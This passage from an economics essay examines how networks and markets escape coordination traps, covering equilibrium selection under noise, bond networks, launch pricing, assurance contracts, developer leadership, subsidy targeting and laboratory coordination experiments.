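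Frankel and Pauzner's own reservations are about how much people have to know. Workers no longer have to guess which equilibrium others have in mind, but they must carry out complicated calculations, trust others to do the same, and agree on how the oil price behaves. Their proof also did not cover Krugman's version of the problem, in which people can move at any time.

### How much history still matters

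Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020), in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, give a formula for the dividing line when the random changes are very small and the benefits rise in proportion to participation. Let *n* be the share of people using a network, *g* the yearly value of other users to each member when everyone has joined, and *r* the interest rate. Each person gets a chance to join or leave *d* times a year on average. Let *θ* be the yearly value of membership apart from other users, after subtracting its cost. A member's yearly gain is then *θ* + *gn*, and people with a chance to choose join if

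*θ* > −*gd*/(*r* + 2*d*) − [*gr*/(*r* + 2*d*)]*n*.

Take *g* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05, so that people get a chance every two years on average and interest is 5 percent. The dividing line runs from −0.476 for an empty network to −0.524 for a full one. A negative *θ* is a net cost, so people join an empty network if its net cost is below 0.476 and stay in a full one if it is below 0.524. Without random changes, either outcome would be possible over a much wider range:

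| Share already using the network | Net costs at which either outcome is possible without shocks | Highest net cost at which people join with very small shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 50% | 0.262 to 0.738 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.524 to 1 | 0.524 |

An empty network can only grow, so its dividing line is at the most optimistic edge of the range. People join whenever they would have joined in the version without shocks had they been sure everyone else would follow. When conditions are on the dividing line, tiny random changes soon send the network into growth or decline. It moves away from the line faster in the direction in which more people can still switch, so it is more likely to go that way. If 20 percent of people are members, 80 percent can join and 20 percent can leave, so the chance of growth is 80 percent. For an empty network it is 100 percent. A full network can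 only shrink, so its dividing line is at the pessimistic edge.

With these numbers, the outcome depends on history only when the net cost is between 0.476 and 0.524. At a cost of 0.5, a network with less than half the population shrinks and one with more than half grows. At a cost of 0.3, people start joining an empty network as soon as they get the chance, although without shocks, pessimism could keep it empty.

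History matters more if people rarely get a chance to switch:

| Average wait for a chance to switch | Highest net cost for joining an empty network | Highest net cost for staying in a full network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| 10 years | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 20 years | 0.333 | 0.667 |

As the wait gets longer still, people care mainly about the network's present size, and the range in which history decides approaches the whole range from 0 to 1. Arthur's buyers, who can never replace their machines, are closest to this extreme. As the wait approaches zero, both limits approach 0.5 and history stops mattering. That is the cutoff from the first example again, at half the value of a full network, and Guimaraes and colleagues confirm that the two methods agree in this case. (They also calculate what a planner would choose, which is generally different.)

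A unique equilibrium can still produce sudden changes that are hard to reverse. In the two-year example, a full network at a cost of 0.5 empties if the cost rises to 0.53. The network stays empty if the cost then returns to 0.5, and fills again only if the cost falls below 0.476. Frankel and Burdzy use the same mechanism to explain recessions that have no large visible cause and do not end when conditions return to what they were. An abrupt change is therefore weak evidence that expectations have shifted by themselves.

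### Occasional mistakes

Random changes in people's choices can also favour one equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population that moves towards whichever choice currently has the higher payoff, though individuals sometimes switch at random. H. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year.

In the first example, with 100 people and a cost of 4, if nobody has joined, about 40 people must join by mistake at the same time before anyone else wants to follow. If everyone has joined, about 60 must leave by mistake at the same time before the rest want to go. When mistakes are rare, 60 mistaken departures are far less likely than 40 mistaken arrivals, so over a long enough time the network is nearly always full. At a cost of 6 the numbers are reversed, and the network is nearly always empty. Mailath and colleagues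 find that in choices of this kind between two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails.

This takes a very long time. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of joining by mistake in any round. Ten people would wait about half a million rounds for four to do so at once. Twenty people would wait about 90 billion rounds for eight. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, a study of government debt, note that the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. In a sizable town, the first equilibrium reached would last longer than any resident's lifetime.

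Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter if people care only about a few neighbours. Suppose 100,000 people live around a circular road, and joining costs each of them 4 but brings 5 for each next-door neighbour who also joins. One neighbour is then enough to make joining worthwhile. If two neighbours join by mistake, they have reason to stay, the people on either side of them have reason to join, and the network spreads around the road. If each person has a 1 percent chance of joining by mistake, about ten such pairs would appear in the first round.

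This resembles Rohlfs's account of how the telephone first spread through pairs of callers. It helps a marketplace or a payment card much less, because their value depends on total use.

### Which mistakes people make

The prediction can also depend on the kind of randomness. Take the network that is worth 10 if at least 80 percent of people join and nothing otherwise, and costs 1 to join. If people make small private errors about the cost, they join, because the average value over all possible shares of people joining is 2, which exceeds the cost. If they instead sometimes choose by mistake, the network is nearly always empty, because in a population of 100 about 80 people must join by mistake to fill it, but only 21 must leave by mistake to empty it.

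Now suppose the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the size of the loss. Someone who joins the empty network loses 1, while someone who leaves the full one loses 9. Filling the network takes about 80 mistakes, for a total loss of about 80. Emptying it takes 21 mistakes, for a total loss of 189. Filling the network is therefore more likely than emptying it, so the full network prevails after all.

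In the example where value rises in proportion to participation, all these methods put the dividing line at a cost of 5. Guimaraes and colleagues noted in a 2017 draft of their survey that the approaches give similar predictions in simple games with two players and two actions, but not in general. Private information has a similar limitation. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that very small errors still leave only one outcome with any number of players and actions. However, which outcome remains may depend on fine details of the errors. They also identify payoffs for which those details make no difference.

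So the argument that payoffs decide the outcome is strongest when the same equilibrium prevails under every plausible kind of noise. In the proportional example, at a cost of 1 or 9, it is hard to find reasonable assumptions under which the other outcome would last. At a cost near 5, a small change in the assumptions could reverse the prediction.

### Government debt as a common reference

Dong and Wu use random choices to separate what a network needs to survive from what it needs to prevail in the long run. Banks and dealers use government bonds as collateral for short-term loans and to hedge against changes in interest rates. The bonds are more useful when more institutions accept them. But each institution must pay for valuation systems, settlement procedures and staff, which cost some institutions less than others.

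In the model, using the bonds is worth *bA* to an institution, where *A* is the share of institutions that use them and *b* is their quality as a common reference. An institution takes part if this exceeds its cost. Suppose the share of institutions with costs below *c* is *c*²/(1 + *c*²), so that a fifth have costs below 0.5, half below 1 and four fifths below 2. If everyone with a cost up to *c* takes part, the last of them just breaks even when

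*b* = *c*/[*c*²/(1 + *c*²)] = *c* + 1/*c*.

A network needs a quality of at least 2 to survive. At that minimum, *c* = 1 and half of the institutions take part. At a quality of 2.5, the participation threshold is 20 percent and the high equilibrium is 80 percent, the same as in Rohlfs's telephone example at a price of 0.16.

To find out which equilibrium prevails, Dong and Wu let institutions reconsider one at a time and assume that costly mistakes are rarer. The answer then depends on a running total. Start with no users, add institutions in order of cost, and record what each gains or loses by joining a network of the size it finds. Those who join below the participation threshold lose, and those who join between the threshold and the high equilibrium gain. If *C*(*A*) is the combined cost of the cheapest share *A* of institutions, the total is

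*bA*²/2 − *C*(*A*).

The high equilibrium prevails in the long run if the total is positive at that equilibrium. In the example, this requires a quality above about 2.18. At a quality of 2.1, a network with more than 35 percent of institutions will grow to 65 percent and can stay there, but over a long enough time the bonds would end up with almost no users.

Dong and Wu prove that the quality needed to prevail is higher than the quality needed to survive, but less than twice as high, whenever the distribution of costs has a single peak and very few institutions have costs near zero. At the lowest quality that allows survival, each institution added before the last would lose by joining and the last would break even, so the total is negative. Doubling the quality doubles the first term of the total, which then equals what the costs would add up to if every institution had the same cost as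 the last one. The others have lower costs, so the total is positive.

These requirements also limit how much debt can serve as a common reference. A small stock of bonds is hard to trade, while a very large one may spread the government's resources over too many claims. Dong and Wu therefore assume that quality first rises and then falls as debt grows. The range of debt in which the network can survive is wider than the range in which it prevails. If debt passes the upper end of the wider range, use drops suddenly. In the example, it falls from half of all institutions to none, and the price of the bonds drops even though their promised payments have not changed.

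These long-run results are of little use for predicting the next ten years. Dong and Wu show that, over any fixed period, a large population with little randomness follows the path set by its initial number of users. The long-run result appears only if the population has enough time to move back and forth between equilibria, which could take extremely long because the value of the bonds depends on total use. Early history can therefore determine which equilibrium people experience, even when payoffs determine the long-run average.

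It also means that a government does not have to wait for a lucky run of mistakes. Suppose the quality is 2.5 but only 10 percent of institutions use the bonds, which is below the threshold of 20 percent. If the government pays users enough to increase the benefit each gets from the others by 50 percent, the bonds become as attractive as if their quality were 3.75, and the network starts to grow. If institutions reconsider once a year on average, it reaches 20 percent in about a year and a half. Soon after that, the government can stop paying, and the network continues to grow to 80 percent. An increase of 25 percent would not be enough, because it would raise the effective quality only to about 3.13, and a network with 10 percent of institutions needs a quality above 3.33 to grow.

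A network whose quality is below 2 would collapse once temporary payments ended. But each new user benefits the existing ones, and if the government counts those benefits too, a network of the right size produces a net gain at any quality above about 1.09. Between 1.09 and 2, the institutions would be better off in total with a network, but they would keep using it only with permanent support.

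## The view that sellers and organisers can solve the problem

A government might pay to get a bond network past its threshold because it wants its own debt to be easy to sell, and many networks and marketplaces have an owner with a similar motive. Spulber (2009) makes the strongest case for this view in *Solving the Circular Conundrum*. Each new buyer or seller benefits other traders, and the firm that runs the market can collect some of that benefit in fees, so it gains by bringing in both sides. A coordination failure should therefore last only where nobody can make money by ending it. How far this is true depends on what a launch costs and how much of the benefit the firm can collect.

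### Launch prices

Rohlfs proposed two ways to launch a telephone service. The more direct is to give it free to a chosen group for a limited time. In the earlier example, with a price of 0.16, the group must contain more than 20 percent of the population if it consists of the keenest people. A random group can be slightly smaller, because it leaves some of the keenest people outside as paying customers. If a random 17 percent have free service, outsiders with tastes above 0.94 will pay to join them, and others will follow. The free offer has to last until those others have joined. Rohlfs wrote that half measures are "worse than useless". If the random group is only 15 percent, the service is worth at most 0.15 to anyone, so nobody pays and the whole cost of the launch is lost.

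Rohlfs's other plan is a low price that rises with the number of subscribers. Schmalensee gives the rule for the earlier example: once the service has a few users, it keeps growing as long as the price stays below *f*(1 − *f*). Suppose the seller charges 0.2*f*, so the price is 0.02 when a tenth of the population subscribes and 0.1 when half does. The service is worth *wf* to someone with taste *w*, so this person gains

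*wf* − 0.2*f* = (*w* − 0.2)*f*.

Anyone with a taste above 0.2 gains from joining at any network size above zero, and gains more as the network grows. Four fifths of the population therefore join, the price ends at 0.16, and nobody who joined has a reason to leave as the network grows. The only remaining problem is an empty network, which is worth nothing and costs nothing, but a small gift to the first few users solves this.

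Glen Weyl's "insulating tariffs" of 2010 extend this idea to platforms that serve several groups. The owner publishes prices that vary with how many people take part, so that each person can decide whether to join without guessing what the others will do. In Weyl's model, a monopoly owner can use these prices to reach any level of participation it wants.

Schmalensee objects that a seller of a new product does not know people's tastes and so does not know which equilibria exist. Suppose tastes are actually spread between 0 and 0.6. Then no network can survive at a price of 0.16, and one that began with free service would empty once everyone had to pay. A price of 0.2*f* works better, because the two thirds of the population with tastes above 0.2 join and the price stops rising at 0.13. But if each subscriber costs 0.1 to serve, the price covers that cost only after half the population has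 joined, so slow growth could mean years of losses.

A launch needs fewer initial users if the population divides into groups that mostly communicate among themselves. If the threshold is one fifth, a seller must sign up 20,000 people in a town of 100,000, but only 1,000 in a college of 5,000. Facebook began in 2004 with an email to about 300 people in one Harvard residence hall. Spulber reports that it had at least 1,200 members within a day and 150,000 at 40 schools within five months. Schmalensee says the founders could have copied this strategy from Rohlfs's discussion of groups.

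### What the owner leaves undone

An owner who can bring the network to any size will choose the most profitable one. If serving subscribers costs nothing, revenue in the telephone example is *f* times *f*(1 − *f*), which is highest when two thirds of the population subscribe at a price of 0.22. The seller and the users as a group each gain 0.148 per head of population, for a total of 0.296, compared with 0.5 if everyone subscribed.

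Weyl traces the shortfall to ordinary monopoly pricing and to the owner undervaluing how much an extra subscriber benefits existing ones. That benefit depends on the existing subscribers' average taste, which is two thirds here. But the owner can raise the price only by the extra amount the least keen subscriber will pay, and that subscriber's taste is one third. A seller can therefore end a coordination failure and still leave the network much too small.

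### Owners who sell at a loss

An owner can also get a technology adopted when it starts behind a rival. In an earlier example, technology A was worth 50 to its first buyer and gained 1 with each purchase, while B was worth 40 and gained 2. Nobody bought B, although it would eventually have been much better. Katz and Shapiro studied such contests in a 1986 article on technology adoption, where some technologies have an owner, called a sponsor. Buyers in the article look ahead, but the simpler buyers in the example are enough to show how a sponsor changes the result.

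Suppose B has an owner, A does not, and both cost nothing to make. The owner can win over the first five buyers with the payments described earlier, which total 30, and give B to the sixth for free. B is then the better technology, so the owner can charge the next five buyers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and recover its money by the eleventh sale.

The owner can also keep the whole improvement. The 101st buyer values B at 240 and A, which nobody has bought, at only 50, so the owner can charge 190 for B, leaving the buyer with 50. The owner has raised total gains but left most buyers worse off than if everyone had bought A, which would have given the 101st buyer 150.

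Katz and Shapiro found that a sponsor can also make an inferior technology win. Suppose technology C is worth 45 to its first buyer and its value rises by 1 with each purchase, so it is always worth 5 less than A with the same number of users. If only C has an owner, payments of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are enough to put it ahead, and the owner again recovers the money by the eleventh sale. When both technologies have owners, Katz and Shapiro found that the advantage goes to the one that will be better later, because its owner has more future profit to spend on early buyers.

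### Paying one user and charging the next

These buyers arrive one at a time and can see what earlier buyers chose. The problem is harder when people decide at the same time and each expects the others to stay out. Suppose two people would each gain 10 from a network if both joined, and joining costs each of them 4. In a strategy economists call divide and conquer, the seller can pay the first person just over 4, so that this person gains by joining even alone. The second person can then count on the first to join, and will pay the seller up to 6.

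| | Pessimistic users | Optimistic users |
|---|---|---|
| First user pays | −4 | 6 |
| Second user pays | 6 | 6 |
| Seller keeps | 2 | 12 |
| Users keep | 10 | 0 |

The total surplus is 12 in both cases, but under pessimism 10 of it goes to the first user and the seller keeps only 2. If the network cost the seller 5 to build, it would still produce a net surplus of 7, but a seller who expected pessimism would not build it because they would lose 3.

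The same calculation works for larger groups. Suppose eleven people each gain 1 for every other member, so a full network is worth 10 to each, and joining again costs 4. The seller offers each person terms that are acceptable even if only the people earlier on the list join. It pays the first four people 4, 3, 2 and 1, charges the fifth nothing, and charges the other six from 1 up to 6. The seller keeps 11 out of a surplus of 66. If joining cost 6, the seller would lose 11 this way, even though a full network would still create a surplus of 44.

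The seller breaks even at a cost of 5, half the value of a full network. As in the previous section, people with slightly different information also join when the cost is below 5. The two thresholds match because people on the seller's list count on anywhere from none to all of the others joining, which averages one half. The seller's method therefore works at costs below 5, where payoffs already favour joining, and loses money at costs between 5 and 10, where everyone would be better off if all joined but joining is risky.

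Ilya Segal analysed offers of this kind for contracts in general. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, apply the idea to competing firms that match two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and find that competition can produce efficient markets but also some inefficient ones. A matching firm can pay one group to register and recover the money from the other. Spulber's examples of non-cash payments include free media content and rewards for consumers. A dealer can also attract the first sellers by buying their goods and holding them until buyers come.

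Paying people to join also has the practical weakness that someone who registers for the money, like the first user in the example, may not use the service.

### When an established owner responds

The owner of an established network can use the same methods to keep a new one out. Suppose two people use a network that is worth 10 to each of them, and its owner charges each of them 5. A new network would be worth 16 to each if both moved, but joining it would cost each of them 4. Moving would raise the total value, after joining costs, from 20 to 24.

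To attract the first user, the new seller must pay 9, which replaces that person's present gain of 5 and covers the joining cost of 4. The old network is then useless to the second user, who will pay up to 12 for the new one, so the new seller makes 3. But if the old owner responds by cutting its fee to zero, the first user would lose 10 by leaving and needs a payment of 14. The new seller would now lose 2 and has to give up, although the users and sellers together would have gained 4 from the move. The old owner can then raise its fee again.

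Evans, in *Economics Of Vertical Restraints For Multi-Sided Platforms*, notes that contractual restrictions on customers or suppliers can help a new platform reach critical mass or prevent a rival from reaching it. An exclusive contract with the best restaurants in a city, for example, could do either, depending on which platform signs it first.

This protection is weaker if people can belong to two networks at once, because a newcomer can attract them without persuading them to leave the old one. Schmalensee thinks this helps explain why MySpace's early lead did not protect it from Facebook.

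### All-or-nothing pledges

Even when nobody owns the network or project that people want, someone can still organise them. The simplest tool is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others agree to pay. Some crowdfunding sites, such as Kickstarter, use these contracts and charge backers only if a campaign reaches its goal.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. Residents may refuse to help because they fear that too few others will come and their work will be wasted, or because they expect the others to build the dike without them. An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted work, but it removes free riding only if it requires everyone to take part, so that any refusal stops the project.

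Even then, the drive can fail because people expect it to. If two or more people refuse to sign, it fails whatever any one person does, so nobody gains by changing their mind. Tabarrok calculates that with 25 people there are more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces the dike. If signing takes even a little effort, only two equilibria remain, one in which everyone signs and one in which nobody does.

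### Paying people who sign if the drive fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay signers a bonus if the drive fails. Suppose ten people each value a project at 100, and it costs 800. The organiser asks each to promise 90, on condition that all ten sign. If anyone refuses, nobody pays, and the organiser gives each person who signed 5. One person's gain is then:

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
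|---|---|---|
| Sign | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. All ten sign, the project goes ahead, and the organiser keeps 100. The organiser never pays the bonus, but the promise has to be credible, because otherwise the 5 in the table would be zero. The bonus also has to be worth more than the trouble of signing. Heijmans (2022), in *The Global Climate Game*, designs a government subsidy that also costs nothing in equilibrium. It corrects for the benefits that contributors to a public good give one another.

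The ten people in this example keep half of the total surplus of 200. An organiser without competitors would raise the price to almost 100 and keep nearly all of the surplus. Tabarrok expects rival organisers to push the price down towards 80, because offering a contract costs little.

Now suppose the drive needs only nine signatures and everyone can use the finished project. Someone who expects all nine others to sign gains 100 by refusing and only 10 by signing, so signing is no longer always best. In the simplest equilibria, exactly nine people sign, the project goes ahead and the tenth person pays nothing, so everyone would like to be the tenth. If they cannot settle who it will be and each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 74 percent in equilibrium. The drive then succeeds only about one time in five, and the organiser loses about 21 on average, mostly from paying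 bonuses.

This problem disappears if people who refuse to sign cannot use the result. They then get nothing, so signing is the best choice no matter how many signatures the drive needs. Telephone networks and marketplaces can usually exclude people who do not join, so the contract suits them better than it suits a dike.

### When the organiser does not know who wants the project

The example also assumes that the organiser knows what the project is worth to each person. If one of the ten valued it at 50, a contract that needed all ten signatures at 90 would fail. Tabarrok analyses a large group whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each known only to that person. The most profitable contract needs signatures from about half the group. The people who value the project at more than 0.5 sign, and they also make up about half the group, so the drive succeeds only about half the time,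 even if the project costs nothing to produce. The organiser also has to offer a bonus about as large as the price, and often has to pay it.

Tabarrok's formula for expected takings, after bonuses but before the cost of the project, is

*V* × *K* × the chance that exactly *K* people sign,

where *K* is the number of signatures needed and *V* is the value to the least keen person who signs. The chance matters because people will pay for something they could get free only to the extent that their own signature might decide the result. With 100 people, *V* is about 0.5, *K* is 50 and the chance is 8 percent, so expected takings are about 2. The project would be worth 50 to the group on average. With 10,000 people, takings rise to about 20, but the value rises to 5,000.

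Tabarrok describes the profit as proportional to the size of the group, but the formula makes it proportional to the square root of the size. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the project above some minimum. The method therefore looks most useful for small groups whose members have similar and well-known needs. Tabarrok reported in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) that Cason and Zubrickas had found in an experiment that refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods. He repeated in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in the laboratory.

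### A large developer who builds first

One participant may be big enough to reach critical mass alone. *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (Rangan, 2026) models a neighbourhood where more homes attract shops and transport, which make every home worth more. Builders must commit money before they know how many others will build.

Suppose there are 100 sites. The cheapest costs £101,000 to build on, the next £102,000, and so on. Prices depend on how many homes the neighbourhood has:

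| Homes built | Price of each home | Cost of the most expensive site used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| 35 | £125,000 | £135,000 |
| 50 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| 65 | £175,000 | £165,000 |
| 80 | £180,000 | £180,000 |

Small builders could settle at either 20 homes or 80, and the participation threshold is 50. A developer who builds on the 20 cheapest sites makes £190,000 if nobody else builds, while one who builds on the 80 cheapest makes £3.16 million. Rangan proves that a large developer who moves first always prefers to build at least up to the high equilibrium. Holding back homes to raise the price would not work, because small builders would build them instead.

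The developer can build 51 of the 80 homes, leave the other 29 to small builders, and make about £2.75 million. Building only 35 would not guarantee this. If nobody followed, homes would sell for £125,000 while the next site would cost £136,000, so small builders would have no reason to follow. Rangan says that a developer with limited capacity need only build more than the low equilibrium, but this contradicts the paper's own analysis of the trap, in which the developer has to be able to reach the threshold.

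Even 51 homes would cost about £6.4 million before the developer sold any, and the plan fails if the threshold is really 60. Rangan assumes everyone knows the costs and the demand. The result also depends on the developer using the same sites as everyone else. A developer with a separate building method and its own costs may not find the push worthwhile. Landowners who saw the plan coming would presumably ask for more money.

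The high equilibrium still has too few homes, because builders cannot charge existing residents for the benefits that new homes bring them. If the benefits of density are strong enough, the developer builds beyond 80, which reduces the shortfall.

Rangan suggests the model could explain why looser zoning near public transport in Chicago produced no extra construction in five years, while Auckland's 2016 reform added about 20,000 homes. Auckland may have crossed a threshold that Chicago did not. But Auckland changed the rules for three quarters of its residential land, and the cities differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the model.

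### Whom to pay

An organiser with a limited budget has to choose whom to support. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, start with two investors whose project succeeds only if both take part. Suppose investing costs each of them 8, and success is worth 10 to the first and 20 to the second. The first invests only if the other is at least 80 percent likely to invest, and the second only if the other is at least 40 percent likely to. Under the risk dominance rule from the previous section, both invest if these percentages add up to at most 100.

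The first investor needs an 80 percent chance that the second will invest, and the second needs a 40 percent chance that the first will. These add up to 120, so the organiser has to remove 20 points. A subsidy of 2 to the first investor does this by lowering the required chance from 80 to 60 percent. The same reduction for the second investor would take a subsidy of 4, and making one of them certain to invest whatever the other does would take 8. The cheapest plan is therefore to subsidise the investor who gains less from success. That investor is hard to persuade by any other means, while the one who gains more responds strongly to a better chance that the other will take part.

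Sákovics and Steiner find that, in a large population, subsidies should go to the groups that influence the project most relative to how much they benefit from its success. The groups' sizes and investment costs do not affect the choice, so paying the people who are already closest to joining can be a mistake. Shopping malls appear to follow this rule when they give large rent discounts to department stores, which attract customers for the other shops but depend little on those shops for sales. Sákovics and Steiner think that rival exchanges, such as those that competed for German bond futures, should similarly favour traders who add a lot of liquidity but do not need it much themselves.

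The rule relies on people having slightly different private information, a condition that often fails in markets with public prices. The subsidy of 2 is also only just enough under risk dominance, and it would not change either investor's decision if each were convinced that the other would stay out. A cautious organiser might prefer to pay the full 8. However, *Unraveling Coordination Problems* warns that overly aggressive intervention might itself cause a coordination failure when payoffs are uncertain.

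Guimaraes and Jardanovski (2022), in *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, find a simpler rule for cases where people make their choices at different times. An organiser with enough money who can commit to future payments should pay people at each moment for the benefit they are giving others at that moment, and ignore any benefit they might give later. This gives people the right incentives even though they themselves look ahead.

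### Why launches still fail

A marketplace needs enough people on both sides. *Failure to Launch* (Evans and Schmalensee, 2010) shows that how many it needs depends on people's tastes, the strength of the network effects and how customers react to one another. According to ten Kate and Niels, Evans and Schmalensee define critical mass as a frontier made up of different combinations of the two groups, rather than as a single number.

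Suppose a booking service charges restaurants and diners 0.16 each. The service is worth, to each restaurant or diner, their taste for it multiplied by the share of the other side that takes part, with tastes spread evenly from 0 to 1 as before. It starts with the keenest 30 percent of restaurants and 18 percent of diners. If diners react first, their share rises to 47 percent, which attracts more restaurants, and both sides grow to 80 percent. If restaurants react first, their share falls to 11 percent, the diners leave, and the service fails.

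It therefore helps to give one side a reason to stay while the other arrives. Evans recalls in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What You Need to Know Before Starting a Platform Business* that the restaurant booking service OpenTable gave up on launching across the United States at once and concentrated on San Francisco and then Chicago. It signed up restaurants first, by offering them table-management software that was useful even if no diners booked online.

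This approach works only if the seller can find something that one side wants for its own sake, and can pay for it until the other side joins. Evans, in *How Long Does a New Platform Have to Ignite or Fizzle*, estimates that new platforms have about 18 to 24 months to reach critical mass, but calls the figure "totally subjective". After two years of losses, investors often cannot tell whether a platform is just short of its threshold or has no high equilibrium to reach. In the telephone example, people would eagerly accept free service both in a town with tastes up to 1 and in a town with tastes up to 0.6, and the difference between the towns would appear only when the seller began to charge.

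## Do people fail to coordinate in laboratory experiments?

Paying people to join a network wastes money if they would have joined anyway. The four views of what decides the outcome disagree first about whether people who know the payoffs reach the better equilibrium without help. A market's history rarely settles this, because nobody can be sure what the payoffs were. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which equilibrium is better, and can give the same choice to many groups.

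### When everyone depends on the lowest effort

The best-known failures come from an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each member of a group chose a number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as an amount of effort, without talking to the others. Each person's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

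If everyone chose 7, each person got $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each got $0.70. But someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 got only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. After each of ten rounds, the players learned the lowest number anyone had chosen.

There were seven groups of 14 to 16 people. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in every one of them was 1. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with later experiments on similar games and gives the lowest choice in the fifth round:

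| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Choosing one number higher costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least that number, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is better than even. In a pair, the other person must be more than 50 percent likely to choose that high. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be more than 95 percent likely to. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise traces the pattern to people's uncertainty about what others will do.

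The large groups suffered a coordination failure in the strict sense, regardless of how they started. *Coordination and Information in Critical Mass Games* (Devetag, 2003) compares them with groups of nine whose payoffs depended on the median choice instead of the lowest. In those groups, the first round completely determined the final outcome. When payoffs depended on the lowest choice, the first round had no influence, and groups drifted to the bottom. A single cautious person can pull down the lowest choice but can hardly move the median.

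### Growing a group from two people

A large group can do much better if it starts small. Weber used the same game with groups of 12 and payoffs 40 cents lower, so a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. The lowest choice fell to 1 in each of the five groups that played all 12 rounds at full size.

In another 12 sessions, two people played for several rounds before the others joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. All 12 people were playing by the last few of the 22 rounds. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of these nine groups stayed at 7 as they grew to full size, one held at 5, one held at 3, and the other four ended at 1. In the remaining three sessions, the newcomers had not seen the earlier results, and the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

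Groups with the same payoffs and the same final size ended up in different equilibria, which supports the view that early history matters. The evidence is not overwhelming, though. If each group counts as one observation, a difference this large between the informed groups and those that started with 12 people would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten.

A group's history affected its choices by shaping what members expected. A good record helped only if newcomers knew about it and existing members knew that the newcomers knew. One group learned to expect its lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several members lowered their choices in advance.

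Weber also describes an experiment in which a participant acting as manager decided when to add people to the group. All four managers added people too quickly, and the lowest choice dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 people with lowest choices of 6 and 7. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that had no manager. People could leave groups or merge them, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups at the efficient outcome.

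Communication is a less reliable remedy. According to Weber's review of earlier work, it helps small groups, but large groups that can communicate still struggle to coordinate on high effort.

### Seven people and a choice of thresholds

Devetag designed a game around critical mass. Seven people each chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of 14 rounds. Each person earned as many points as the number they chose if at least that many people chose it, and nothing otherwise. For example, a person who chose 3 earned 3 points if at least three people chose 3, and a person who chose 7 earned 7 points only if all seven did. In a second version, each person whose number reached its threshold also earned one point for every other person who chose it, so everyone earned 13 points if all seven chose 7.

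| What players learned after each round | Number of groups | Groups that reached 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices | 12 | 7 |
| Everyone's choices (version with extra points) | 12 | 9 |
| The median choice and their own payoff | 5 | 0 |
| Only their own payoff | 5 | 0 |

Few groups reached 7 immediately. In the first version, where players would see everyone's choices, less than a quarter of players chose 7 in the first round. Several groups then moved up one number at a time. In one, the most common choice was 3 for six rounds, then 4 for two rounds, then 5, 6 and 7. Another group settled on 7 by the sixth round.

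Devetag thinks that success depended on people choosing 7 as a signal to the others, even though they earned nothing that round. In the successful groups in the first version, people who had just earned nothing had less to lose by choosing 7, and they chose it in the next round 40 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for people who had just earned something.

The rules also limited the harm from experimenting. If all seven people are choosing 3, four of them can try something else and the other three still get their 3 points. In the lowest-effort game, one person who tries a lower number hurts everyone. This may be why showing people everyone's choices had opposite effects in the two games. When van Huyck and colleagues did this with large groups in the lowest-effort game, the groups dropped to the lowest number faster.

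The cost of revealing one's choice to others can also affect coordination. In the experiment in *Overcoming coordination failure in a critical mass game*, people chose an action and then decided whether to pay to reveal it to their group. Half of the groups escaped a coordination failure when revealing was cheap, and none did when it was expensive.

### A product that needs three buyers or six

The closest laboratory equivalent of Rohlfs's telephone is in Etziony and Weiss (2001), *Coordination and Critical Mass in a Network Market*. Seven students each decided, for up to ten rounds at a given price, whether to buy a product whose value depended on the number of buyers. They knew these values, in hundredths of an Israeli shekel, and learned the number of buyers after each round:

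| Number of buyers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each buyer | 0 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 180 | 230 |

Each buyer gains if at least three people buy at a price of 30, or at least six at a price of 170. If all seven buy, each gains 200 at the lower price and 60 at the higher one.

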